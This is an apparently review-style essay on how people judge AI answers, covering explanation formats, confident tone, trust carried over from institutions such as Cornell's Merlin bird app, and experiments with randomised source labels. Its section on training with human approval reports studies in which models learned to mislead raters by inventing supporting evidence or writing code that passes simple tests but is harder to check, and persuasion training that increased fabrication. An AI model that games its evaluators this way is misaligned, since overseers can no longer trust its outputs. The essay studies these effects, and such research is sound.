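After each judgement, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of two-sided ones, 64.0% of trace summaries and 56.5% of full traces. A developer who relied on these ratings would choose one-sided explanations over full traces, even though people accepted the most wrong answers with one-sided explanations and accuracy was slightly lower (58.3%, against 60.4% with full traces).

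The ratings are also a poor guide to what participants were asked about. DeepSeek V3 saw only the problem and R1's answer, so its one-sided explanations could not report how R1 had reached that answer. The trace was at least part of that process, but raw traces are long and repetitive. In the trace for the integral, R1 checks several times that a function is symmetrical, and keeps checking after reaching the answer.

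Traces that people found helpful went with worse judgements:

| Full traces | Rated helpful | Rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 86.7% | 35.6% |
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 66.7% |
| False trust | 43.9% | 35.5% |

These results don't show that a helpful trace makes people worse at spotting errors. Participants rated each trace after judging the answer, so the judgement may have influenced the rating. People who have just accepted or rejected an answer have reason to rate the working in a way that fits their decision. The quality of the trace could also affect both the judgement and the rating. The published percentages imply that about 55% of the answers with "helpful" traces were right, compared with 44% of those with "unhelpful" ones, so people may have disliked some traces because the working was bad. Participants also accepted nearly all the answers with helpful traces, which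 made them about as accurate as the AI on those answers.

Participants who found a trace unhelpful may also have been more careful readers in general. Researchers can't assign ratings at random, but they could randomly assign clearer and less clear versions of the same trace and compare people's judgements. The pattern didn't hold for two-sided explanations, where accuracy was higher when people found the explanation helpful (64.0%) than when they didn't (50.9%).

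In a comparison of ways to lay out a model's working, people also checked solutions less accurately in the most popular format than in plain step-by-step working. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats, some with an error the researchers had inserted. The most popular format, with 26% of the votes, presented a plan and then the steps that carried it out. With this format, people identified the faulty step in 57.1% of the flawed solutions and reported errors in 19.2% of the sound ones. With plain step-by-step working, the figures were 95.5% and 7.7%. Each participant judged one solution per format, so the difference in false alarms may come down to three or four people. The final answers were all correct before the researchers inserted errors, so the study tested whether people can find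 a faulty step, not whether they would reject a wrong answer from the model.

### Length and tone

Longer explanations make people more confident in a model's answer but no better at judging whether it is correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) showed this with 301 participants and three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini). Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

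The researchers measured discrimination as how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. With the models' usual explanations, people scored about 0.6. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not include.

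In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Some responses, about nine words long, contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Others added a short or long reason. For GPT-3.5, the median response was 34 words with a short reason and 115 with a long one. Each increase in length raised people's confidence, but discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no difference by about four to one. Palod and colleagues' participants did benefit from explanations, perhaps because they had studied the subjects and could follow the working.

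People did respond to stated uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues selected cases where the wording matched the probability the model had assigned, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. People's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones better in those cases than with the usual explanations. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

A confident tone can also make people less likely to report errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an image, a short description of a situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was acceptable. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the reasoning chains that contradicted themselves, 66.3% of those with invented details, 39.4% of those that left out an important step, and 15.5% of those with no errors. Words such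 as "definitely" and "obvious" reduced the odds of reporting an error by almost 40% compared with a neutral tone, while trust stayed the same. That estimate combines flawed and sound reasoning, so the tone may have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without affecting their ability to see real ones.

In Park and colleagues' study, people's trust mostly tracked whether they agreed with the verdict (a correlation of 0.82). This is less surprising for moral questions than for arithmetic, because readers have no answer key, and a verdict they agree with is some evidence of good judgement. But it makes trust ratings poor evidence of whether raters checked the reasoning.

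### Why training on approval can reward persuasion

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. When raters can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one, both earn the same reward.

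The share of outputs that raters approve is

approval = p × H + (1 − p) × F

where p is the share of outputs that are right, and H and F are again the shares of right and wrong outputs that people accept. Training can increase approval by raising any of the three, but only a higher p makes the answers better. The gain from a higher p depends on the raters' discrimination, H − F. Palod and colleagues' participants had an H − F of about 6 points when they saw only the answer. With raters like these, making ten more answers in every hundred correct would increase approval by just 0.6 points. Adding a one-sided explanation increased it by almost 9 points, from 57.3% to 66.0%, with no change in the answers. Two-sided explanations left approval at 57.3%, so training on approval would favour one-sided explanations even though people made better judgements with two-sided ones.

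In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two small models. One answered questions about long stories, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 points while accuracy hardly changed. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The story model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model had learned to write code that passed simple tests but was harder to read.

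These results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. In the formula, p could hardly rise and the reward barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so the model could increase its reward mainly by being more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

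Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on the choice of model or prompt. They agree that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

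*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for how far it shifts people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. Such a reward favours anything that persuades, whether or not it is honest. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a political study with 76,977 participants in which prompting and further training after the initial stage increased persuasiveness far more than model size did.

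Training a model to have a pleasant manner can make it less reliable, as the title of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) indicates. The persuasion research suggests that this sort of trade-off is avoidable. Starting from a stronger model, telling it which strategies to use and including honesty in the reward made models both better behaved and more persuasive.

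## How users carry trust from an institution to its model

A user who can't judge an answer or its explanation can still judge the organisation behind them. Merlin is useful for studying this because its maker, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, has a long history of bird science and conservation.

### The Merlin interviews

In July and August 2022, Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 Merlin users by video for about an hour each. They advertised in online groups for birders and for people working on AI, wrote to people who had posted about the app on Twitter, and chose participants with a wide range of knowledge. Seven were beginners with birds, six intermediate and seven experienced, and each group included someone who used, studied or worked with AI every day. All but one used the app at least once a week.

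The researchers told participants that they had no connection with Merlin's developers. They asked how accurate and trustworthy the app was, how participants could tell when it was wrong, and when they chose to use it. They also described two imaginary situations with more at stake. In one, a vet needs to know the species of a sick bird before treating it. In the other, a game show contestant can win or lose money by identifying birds and has only one source of help.

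Kim and colleagues first read five interview transcripts for patterns. They then adopted Mayer and colleagues' model of trust, drew up a list of codes from it, and applied them to all 20 interviews. The three headings of ability, integrity and benevolence therefore came from the researchers, not the participants.

Most participants judged Merlin's ability from their own experience and thought it was right nine or ten times out of ten. One assumed it was accurate because so many people used it. Participants judged its integrity from Cornell's reputation. Fourteen of the 20 knew that Cornell had made the app, but none knew how it worked, since Cornell had not made that public. They judged its benevolence from the reputation of the birding community, which one participant described as a place where everybody tries to be accurate. Some contrasted Merlin with advertising or with voice assistants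 that might be monitoring them. Two were glad for the app to use their data.

Ability and integrity are hard to separate here. The participant who gave Cornell's name as a reason for trusting the app praised the lab's "excellent, excellent stuff" and advised anyone learning about birds to "just go straight to Cornell". These comments praise Cornell's competence at least as much as its honesty. Kim and colleagues say in their discussion that the reputations of Cornell and of the birding community shaped participants' views of all three qualities.

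### Trusting the app but checking the bird

Participants who generally trusted Merlin did not accept all of its identifications. Many were more sceptical when the app identified a species that was rare in the area, or when the bird was one of the many small brown species that even ornithologists find hard to tell apart. Some compared details such as bill shape in their photograph and the app's reference photographs. Others tried to see a bird that the app had identified only by sound, or asked experienced birders online. Four participants disregarded identifications they couldn't confirm, and one of them never added a bird to their personal records based on the app's identification alone.

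Even people who trusted the app disagreed about when to use it in the imaginary situations. Some thought it was worth trying on the sick bird, if only to narrow down the possibilities. Others expected it to fail, because sick birds are often young ones that are hard to identify, or because the developers had probably not trained it on sick birds. On the game show, one participant would have used Merlin to identify a bird by its sound but searched the web for a bird they could see. Cornell's name was the same in every case, so it can't explain these differences, which came from what participants knew about birds and the app.

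Three participants lacked that knowledge and said they could not assess the app's accuracy or reject a wrong identification, especially without another source. One said the app had been perfect as far as they knew, but added, "I don't know enough to know if it would be making mistakes". Two of the three worked with AI or studied it, so understanding the technology did not make up for knowing little about birds. All three knew that Cornell had made the app.

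Interviews like these can show which reasons people give for their trust, but not how much each reason matters. All the participants were active users, so the sample left out people who had tried Merlin and given up on it, perhaps despite Cornell's name. The interviews also can't show that the name caused anyone's trust. Merlin is usually right, so a user might come to trust it through experience and mention Cornell only when a researcher asks for reasons. Users can also know who made the app without trusting it for that reason, and Kim and colleagues quote only one participant who said outright that they trusted it because of who made it.

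Surveys can measure the link between a model's reputation and users' trust in it, but the results are hard to interpret. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found a weak correlation (0.23) between students' ratings of ChatGPT's reputation and their trust in it. Reputation did not predict trust once the analysis included qualities such as expertise. But if a good reputation makes people think a system is more expert, that analysis would attribute reputation's effect to expertise. Separating the effect of a name from the effects of the qualities people associate with it requires an experiment that assigns names at random.

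### The theory of trust transfer

The idea that trust passes from one thing to another entered computing through research on online shopping. In the 1990s, web shoppers had to decide whether to buy from companies they had never heard of. In an experimental study of the effects of the nature and direction of hypertext links, Stewart and Zhang (2002) define trust transfer as basing initial trust in an unknown person or organisation on its relationship with another source of trust, such as a well-known company.

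Stewart (1999), in *Transference as a Means of Building Trust in World Wide Web Sites*, explained the process with balance theory, a 1950s idea from social psychology. People feel uncomfortable when their attitudes toward connected things clash. Suppose a reader trusts a computer magazine whose website links to an unfamiliar shop. The reader will feel most at ease if they trust the shop too. They could also resolve the tension by trusting the magazine less, or by deciding that the two have little to do with each other. Similarly, a birder who trusts Cornell and gets a string of bad identifications might think less of Cornell, or might conclude that the ornithologists had little to do with the software.

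Balance theory predicts what people will feel comfortable believing, which may have little to do with whether the shop is honest. A reputation can pass to someone who has done nothing to earn it. In a 1968 study that Stewart cites, taxi drivers distrusted passengers associated with certain neighbourhoods even when those passengers were elsewhere at the time.

To test the theory, Stewart planned an experiment in which people would shop for a laptop, starting from a copy of a trusted website with no links, one link or several links to invented shops. Some would see a picture of a building on a shop's site, suggesting that the company also had a physical store. *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (Stewart, 2003) later reported an experiment on the effects of both links and pictures of buildings. A link made people think that the two organisations were more similar and more likely to do business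 with each other, and people who thought so trusted the linked site more. The picture made people more willing to buy, although a dishonest shop could easily put one up too.

Stewart expected a link from a trusted site to transfer more trust when it is the only link than when it is one of a hundred, because members of a small group seem to have more in common. The theory also predicts that trust based on judging a party's incentives should transfer less easily, since an associate may have different incentives. For example, someone might trust a bank's payments because regulators inspect them, but that is no reason to trust a chatbot the bank bought from another company.

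Renner, Lins and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to AI. They point out that people often know little about an AI technology but are familiar with companies such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon. In their survey of 432 online workers about self-driving cars, trust passed from known companies to the makers of self-driving cars, and from known technologies to the cars. This fits the theory, but a survey can't easily distinguish transfer from a general tendency to trust, since someone inclined to trust car makers may also be inclined to trust self-driving cars.

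The name users see on a language model may not belong to the organisation that trained it. Some universities, for example, offer their own chatbots, built on a language model that they use as a service. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) predicts that a university's branding will raise trust in such a chatbot, and that the effect will depend on how much people trust the university. The paper's reasons are that the university is familiar and seems to have little interest in profit. These may be good reasons to expect the university to handle students' data responsibly, but they are much weaker reasons to expect the model's answers to be right.

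### Cues and mental shortcuts

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) offers an explanation of why reputation should matter more to some users than to others, which balance theory doesn't explain. It draws on research into how people judge websites. Users can't observe a model's trustworthiness directly, so they rely on cues, meaning any information in or around the system that affects their trust. Cues include the model's answers, accuracy figures, explanations, other people's reviews, the look of the screen and the maker's name.

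People process cues in two ways. In systematic processing, they reason carefully about the information. In heuristic processing, they apply a rule of thumb, such as "a well-known source is reliable" or "if many people use it, it must be good". They are more likely to use rules of thumb when they lack the ability or motivation to reason carefully. Ability includes knowledge of the subject and of AI, and being busy or tired can reduce it.

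Two quotations from the Merlin interviews fit this account. The participant who said they trusted the app because of Cornell had only recently started birding, and the one who inferred its accuracy from its popularity knew nothing about birds. Two people are far too few to establish a pattern, and more experienced users may have relied on Cornell's name without saying so. But there is reason to expect beginners to rely on the name more, because they have far less other evidence. An expert can also judge an identification by the bird's markings, its song, the season and the location.

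Liao and Sundar illustrate the difference with HealthChecker, an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses to patients and sends them to their doctors. The doctor can compare a suggestion with her own diagnosis and tell whether the symptoms highlighted in an explanation make medical sense. The patient can do neither, and may accept the suggestion because it agrees with his own guess or trust the app simply because it offers an explanation. Liao and Sundar think he would do better to rely on who made the app and whether a review board has approved it.

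They think it is reasonable to rely on a shortcut that usually works, because nobody can examine everything. They suggest three tests for a cue: the developer must use it truthfully, it must reflect something about the model's real trustworthiness, and it must lead the intended users to trust the model about as much as they should. They also recommend cues that are expensive to produce, such as independent audits, because untrustworthy developers will find these harder to fake.

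Liao and Sundar's example shows that these tests are difficult to apply to a name. They class the patient's reliance on the app's maker and its review board as well founded, but they invented the company and assumed that it was honest. The review board is also part of the company, so if the company were careless, the board might be too, and the patient would see the same certificate. As for expense, a good name takes years to earn, but its owner can attach it to a new product for almost nothing. A maker that depends on its name has a reason not to attach it to a bad product, but that reason is weaker if users can't tell that the product is bad.

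### Trusting the maker

Someone who trusts Merlin only because Cornell made it may really be trusting Cornell. Duenser and Douglas (2023) argue in *Who to Trust, How and Why* that trusting an AI system because of its developer means trusting an organisation. This partly answers philosophers who object that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. A user can rely on the technology while trusting the people responsible for it, who have motives and can keep or break promises.

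Users' trust in an institution can differ from their trust in its model. Duenser and Douglas note that people may distrust a company's values but still use its products, because the products have worked well for them, because regulations protect them, or because their employer leaves them no choice. Conversely, a user can think highly of a laboratory and find its latest model useless. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) describes research in which trust in an AI system depended only partly on trust in the organisation behind it. People who lose trust in an algorithm may also lose trust in the organisation. *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains* (2024) describes trust in an employee or organisation affecting trust in a language model.

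Trust in the maker also affects how people should read explanations. Duenser and Douglas point out that a user who relies on an explanation must trust the developer to provide one that accurately represents how the system works. People can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, so a birder who looks at a heatmap in a Cornell app has to trust Cornell that the heatmap is faithful. If the birder also trusts the identification because it comes from Cornell, the heatmap gives them no independent reason to believe it.

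### When a name is good evidence

Whether people should trust a model for its maker's sake depends on how much the name reveals about the model. Suppose that every bird model is either good, and right 95% of the time, or weak, and right 70% of the time. A user thinks there is a 90% chance that a well-known laboratory's model is good, and a 50% chance that an unknown developer's is. The accuracy they should expect from the laboratory's model is

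0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

For the unknown developer's model, the same calculation gives 82.5%, a difference of ten percentage points. It is therefore reasonable for a user who knows only the developers' names to choose the laboratory's app.

Now suppose the user checks 20 answers and finds that 15 are right. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the model is good by 95/70, or about 1.36, because a good model is that much more likely to give one. Each wrong answer divides the odds by 6, because a weak model makes six times as many mistakes. Together, the 20 answers divide the odds by about 80, so the odds for the laboratory's model fall from 9 to 1 in favour to about 9 to 1 against.

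| | Known laboratory | Unknown developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Before any checks** | | |
| Chance that the model is good | 90% | 50% |
| Expected accuracy | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| **After 15 right out of 20** | | |
| Chance that the model is good | 10% | 1% |
| Expected accuracy | 72.5% | 70.3% |
| **After 19 right out of 20** | | |
| Chance that the model is good | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Expected accuracy | 94.9% | 94.6% |

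After 20 checks, the name makes little difference, whatever their results. In this example, the name counts for about as much as seven right answers in a row, and two wrong answers in a row would reduce the chance that the laboratory's model is good from 90% to 20%. Real models vary more than this and real users don't calculate odds, but whatever the exact figures, a name should matter most at the start and less as users gain experience with the model.

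A laboratory could reach 90% by testing its models before release. Suppose half of all newly trained bird models are good, and the laboratory releases nine out of ten of its good ones but only one out of ten of its weak ones. Then 90% of its released models will be good. It could also reach 90% by building better models in the first place. But if it built average models and released all of them, the chance that a released model was good would stay at 50%, however famous the laboratory was.

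The calculation also assumes that the user can recognise a wrong answer. A beginner who missed all five mistakes would count 20 right answers out of 20. Even with the unknown developer, they would then be 99.8% sure that a weak model was good. The Merlin user who found the app perfect, as far as they knew, is in this position. Experience doesn't correct a misleading reputation for people who can't check the answers, and it may strengthen it.

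Beginners can do some of the checks that Merlin users described, such as comparing photographs or asking an experienced birder, because these require little knowledge. Someone else can also do the checking and publish the results, but a published track record is useful only if it covers the user's kind of task.

### One name for every answer

A maker's name can help a user choose between two apps or decide how much to trust an app on average, but it can't help them tell which of the app's answers are wrong, because the name is the same on every answer. In the example, the user should expect about 185 of every 200 answers from the laboratory's model to be right and 15 to be wrong. A user who relied on the name alone would accept right and wrong answers at the same rate, so their discrimination would be zero even if the laboratory fully deserved its reputation.

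Goodman's *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys* reports a 2023 test in which researchers ran Merlin's sound identification on two devices at the same time and place. The devices produced different lists of species in 57% of the surveys, perhaps because their microphones or positions differed. When the lists differed, at least one of them must have missed a bird or included one that wasn't there, and Cornell's reputation doesn't help a user decide which.

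A user can still reasonably let a developer's name affect how closely they look at each answer. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as challenging a right one. By the threshold formula given earlier, a user should then challenge an answer from the known laboratory's model only if the impression it gives is at least about 12 times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. For the unknown developer's model, the threshold is about 5 times. In signal detection terms, the name changes the user's bias but not their sensitivity.

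The user's sensitivity has to come from things that vary from one answer to the next. Merlin's experienced users considered how rare the species was, how hard it was to identify and how well the photographs matched. An explanation also varies from answer to answer, so in principle it could support this sensitivity in a way that an institution's name can't. But the explanation has to look different when the answer is wrong, and a language model's fluent explanations often look the same either way.

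### From common birds to rare ones

An average can also mislead when users apply it to a harder task. For example, Goodman and colleagues compared Merlin's sound identification, launched in 2021, with people counting birds at the same time in 144 surveys. Of the app's detections, 86% were correct, not far below the people's 92%. But the app made only 222 detections to their 382, and over the whole study it reported 12 species that weren't there. Goodman recommends using the app as a second observer and having people settle any disagreements.

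Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* (2023) describes what happened when users sent Merlin's identifications to eBird, Cornell's public database of bird sightings. Volunteers check unusual reports before they enter the database. In a typical migration season, one reviewer in Maryland used to get up to 50 reports of uncommon species that needed more evidence, but his workload had grown dramatically as more people relied on Merlin. Users reported a South American jay in a Michigan garden and a European plover in Arkansas.

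Those errors are easy to spot. Reviewers worried more about native birds such as the Philadelphia Vireo, an uncommon species whose song is very similar to the common Red-eyed Vireo's. Telling them apart requires following the rhythm of the song over time, but Merlin analysed sound in three-second pieces. For the same reason, it often mistook mockingbirds for the species they were imitating.

Even an app that was equally accurate on both vireos would often be wrong when it named the rare one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 190 Red-eyed Vireos and 10 Philadelphia Vireos sing, and the app identifies 90% of each correctly but mistakes the rest for the other species. It would name the Philadelphia Vireo 28 times and be wrong 19 of those times.

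| The app's answer | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-eyed Vireo | 171 | 1 | 99% |
| Philadelphia Vireo | 9 | 19 | 32% |

The app is right 90% of the time overall, and 99% of the time when its answer is the common species. A user who trusted it equally when it answered Philadelphia Vireo would be wrong two times out of three. In Lee and See's terms, this is a failure of resolution and specificity, because the user has the same level of trust for tasks on which the app's reliability differs greatly. eBird's guide *Merlin Sound ID* makes a similar point: if the app were 80% accurate, six species on a list of 30 would be wrong. The guide notes that the app seems better at common species than rare ones, and advises users to try to see every bird the app suggests, especially the unusual ones.

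It isn't clear how much Cornell's name contributed to the questionable reports. Users may have trusted the app because it had been right about the robins and sparrows in their gardens, though that was weak evidence that it could identify a more difficult bird. Some of the extra reports may also have been correct. Audubon quotes Merlin's project manager, who thought that birders had probably been overlooking Philadelphia Vireos and that the app was helping to correct this.

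Someone who can do a hard task can usually do related easier ones, so trust in a person often carries over well from one task to another. Participants in the Merlin interviews expected the app to struggle with the birds that people find difficult, and Kim and colleagues could not tell whether it did. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reviews research in which people used performance on one task to predict performance on another. They predicted fairly well for other people but poorly for language models, partly because they assumed a model would find the same things hard as a person would.

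In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people predicting where a model would succeed, across 79 tasks. The predictions followed consistent patterns, but the models' performance often didn't match them. When mistakes were costly, more capable models such as GPT-4, now an old model, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. Strong performance in one area encouraged people to use a model in others where it was less reliable.

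A maker's name can lead users to the same mistake on a larger scale, because a company may put one name on a chatbot that writes poems, checks contracts and interprets blood tests. Duenser and Douglas give the example of a medical system that people may rightly trust for medical advice but have no reason to trust for legal advice. That limit would be fairly obvious in a system built only for medicine, but a general chatbot answers medical and legal questions on the same screen, under the same name and in the same confident prose.

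## How much a name changes trust

A birder who trusts Merlin, Cornell's bird identification app, may be responding to the university's name, the app's track record, or both. Researchers can separate the two with a randomised-label experiment, in which they show people identical outputs under randomly assigned names. Any difference in trust between the groups, beyond chance, then comes from the name.

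### Designing the experiment

Suppose researchers take 40 identifications from a bird app, half of them wrong, and show them to four groups. One group reads that Cornell made the app, another sees the name of a real but little-known developer, a third sees an invented name, and the last sees no name. Participants accept or reject each identification, earn a bonus for every right decision, and then rate how much they trust the app.

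Nobody can have heard of the invented name, so if people trust an app with that name more than one with no name, they are responding to how the name sounds or to the app having a name at all. The gap in trust between Cornell and the invented name is the best measure of what reputation adds. Comparing the little-known developer with the invented name shows whether people treat a real company they don't recognise differently from a fictional one.

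Each participant should see only one name. People who judged some answers under Cornell's name and others under a stranger's could easily guess the study's purpose and try to appear fair.

The wrong answers matter because a name can raise acceptance in two quite different ways, as these invented results show.

| Invented results | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right decisions | Sensitivity (d′) |
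|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.52 |
| Famous name, first outcome | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.59 |
| Famous name, second outcome | 75% | 65% | 55% | 0.29 |

In both outcomes, the famous name raises overall acceptance from 60% to 70%. In the first, people accept more right and wrong answers alike, but can tell them apart about as well as before. In the second, their sensitivity to the difference falls by nearly half, which could happen if they trusted the name and stopped looking closely at the photographs. A trust rating might rise equally in both cases, so researchers also need to record whether people accept each answer.

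People may also have a sensible reason to trust a famous name, if they take it as a sign of accuracy. To test for this, researchers can tell some participants how accurate the app is and see whether the name still makes a difference. Studies of automated driving have used this kind of design. In *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, Kraus, Forster and colleagues (2019) introduced 519 people online to a driving system. Participants read that its reliability was low or high and that its brand had a below-average, average or above-average reputation, and the researchers measured their trust three times. An earlier paper by Forster, Kraus and colleagues (2018), *Calibration of Trust Expectancies in Conditionally Automated Driving*, studied brand and reliability information together with introductory videos. Online participants have no car to depend on, so studies like these measure expectations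 rather than reliance.

The full experiment would have to be large. If people accept 60% of answers under the invented name and 65% under the famous one, researchers need nearly 1,500 judgements per name for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The real number is higher, because this calculation assumes independent judgements and those made by the same person are not independent. Testing whether the name affects wrong answers more than right ones takes about four times as many judgements for a difference of the same size.

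### Why rating studies should hide names

Names can distort a study even when it isn't about brands. Suppose a team asks people to rate explanations from a famous company and a start-up, with both names visible. The scores then reflect both the quality of each text and the reputation of its source. No later analysis can separate the two, because each name always appears with the same provider's text.

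*Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) shows how to keep companies' reputations from affecting ratings of their models. Its 117 participants gave 1,392 ratings of texts that four language models wrote for academic, professional and personal purposes. Participants saw only the labels "Model A" to "Model D", and the researchers randomised the order of the tasks and of the texts within each task. Each label referred to the same model throughout a participant's session, so someone who disliked Model A's first text could rate its second lower as a result. But the companies' reputations could not affect the ratings unless participants guessed which model was which.

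In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 undergraduates on a digital circuits course compared answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini two at a time, knowing which model wrote each one. The researchers named the models deliberately, to reproduce how students really choose between AI tools, including the influence of brand recognition. This is a reasonable aim, but if students prefer one model's answers, the study can't show whether they prefer the answers or the name.

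A study can measure both the quality of the explanations and the effect of the company's name by hiding the names from a random half of the raters. Suppose a famous company's explanations average 4.2 out of 5 with the name visible and 3.8 without it, while a start-up's average 3.9 and 4.0. The famous company scores higher only when raters see the names. Showing its name raises its average by 0.4 points, and the researchers can measure this without mislabeling any explanations. They would have to swap the labels, though, to learn how the famous name would affect ratings of the start-up's explanations.

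Hiding a name works only if raters can't guess it. Experienced users may recognise a chatbot's usual phrases or layout, so researchers should ask raters at the end to guess the source of each text. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, ran such a check on answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on a telemedicine website and the rest from GPT-3, by then an old language model. The 98 participants identified the source correctly between 50% and 53% of the time, about what chance would produce, although they were fairly confident in their guesses.

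The same study suggests that experts need blinding too. Physicians who knew the source of each answer rated the AI's answers significantly below the doctors' for accuracy, strength and completeness, while those who did not know rated the two about equally. But the two groups were small and made up of different physicians, so part of the difference could come from some physicians rating more strictly than others. Three of those who knew the source had also rated the AI's answers before. Randomly assigning physicians to the two conditions would make a firmer test.

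### Labels that name a type of source

In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues came close to the ideal design. They had four physicians judge GPT-3's answers, and used those judgements to choose 30 high-accuracy and 30 low-accuracy answers. They then added 30 answers by doctors. Each of 100 participants rated ten answers drawn at random from the 90, after reading a randomly assigned statement that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by an AI.

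The labels had little effect on most ratings, including whether people thought an answer was valid and whether they would follow its advice. The main exception was that people rated the AI's accurate answers as more trustworthy when they were labeled "Doctor" than when they were labeled "AI" or "Doctor assisted by AI". The "Doctor" label had no significant effect on trust in the inaccurate answers.

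Shekar and colleagues interpret this to mean that a trusted source raises trust only if the answer is also good. If they are right, the label helped people tell good answers from bad ones, because it widened the gap in trust between them. But finding a significant effect on one set of answers and not on another does not show that the two effects differ. Only about 33 people saw each label, and each of them rated three or four answers of each kind. The researchers also collected eight ratings for each of three kinds of answer. With 24 comparisons, about one would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if labels had no effect.

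The experiment is still a good model for research on names. It assigned the labels at random, put the same labels on good and bad answers, and had experts establish which answers were good. Its main gaps are that participants only imagined being the patient, so nobody acted on the advice, and that no group in the experiment rated the answers without a label. An earlier group had rated them unlabeled, and gave average trust ratings of 4.26 out of 5 for the AI's accurate answers, 4.06 for its inaccurate ones and 3.85 for the doctors' answers.

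Including a group that sees no label can change how researchers interpret the result. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) studied how labels affect people's judgements of fallacious arguments and asked participants how much they trusted the commenter.

| Label on the comment | Average trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.52 to 3.86 |
| Human + AI | 3.39 | 3.21 to 3.56 |
| AI + Human | 3.06 | 2.88 to 3.23 |
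| AI | 2.93 | 2.76 to 3.10 |
| None | 2.83 | 2.65 to 3.01 |

Compared with no label, the "Human" label raised trust by 0.86 points, and the "AI" label made no clear difference. The gap between the "Human" and "AI" rows therefore doesn't show that people trust a comment less when they learn that an AI wrote it. However, people who saw no label may have suspected an AI anyway, in which case they learned nothing new from the "AI" label.

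Neither experiment compared brands. A doctor and an AI are different kinds of source, with different training and legal responsibilities, and people have opinions about both that are unrelated to any company. The effect of changing "AI" to "Doctor" is therefore a poor guide to the effect of changing one AI company's name to another's, which could be much smaller.

### Brand names on identical results

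The closest precedent for a brand experiment on language models comes from search engines in the 2000s. In *The Effect of Brand on the Evaluation of IT System Performance*, Jansen, Zhang and Schultz showed 32 participants search results with identical content and presentation under four brands: Google, Yahoo!, MSN and an engine built for the study. Participants rated how relevant the results were, and average ratings for the highest-rated and lowest-rated brands differed by 25%. Jansen and colleagues put the value of a positive brand at about 15% of perceived performance.

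The 25% figure probably overstates the effect of a typical brand. With only 32 participants, chance could have produced a noticeable gap between the best and worst of the four names even if all four worked equally well. The 15% estimate is a better starting point, though it too comes from a small laboratory study of an older technology. Search users can open a page and see whether it is relevant, which is often easier than checking a chatbot's medical advice. If people rely on names more when they can't check, brands could matter more for chatbots.

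Jansen and colleagues also found that people were more engaged when searching with the lesser-known engines. This fits the possibility that a famous name makes users check less, as in the second outcome of the bird experiment. But the results were the same under every brand, and people rated their relevance instead of accepting or rejecting answers, so the experiment could not show whether famous names made people worse at spotting bad results.

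Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment that randomly assigns rival AI companies' names to identical language model answers, some right and some wrong, and measures which answers people accept. The causal effect of a company's name on how much people rely on its model is therefore unmeasured.

One experiment on health advice partly tests whether a name changes trust, since one of its labels was a real product name. According to PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, people trusted advice no more when it was attributed to a specialised "AI nurse" than when it was attributed to ChatGPT. But the two labels differ in both fame and specialism, and the effects of these could have cancelled out. People might have trusted ChatGPT because they knew it and the AI nurse because it sounded like an expert. Comparing an "AI nurse" from a famous company with one from an unknown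 company would be a better test.

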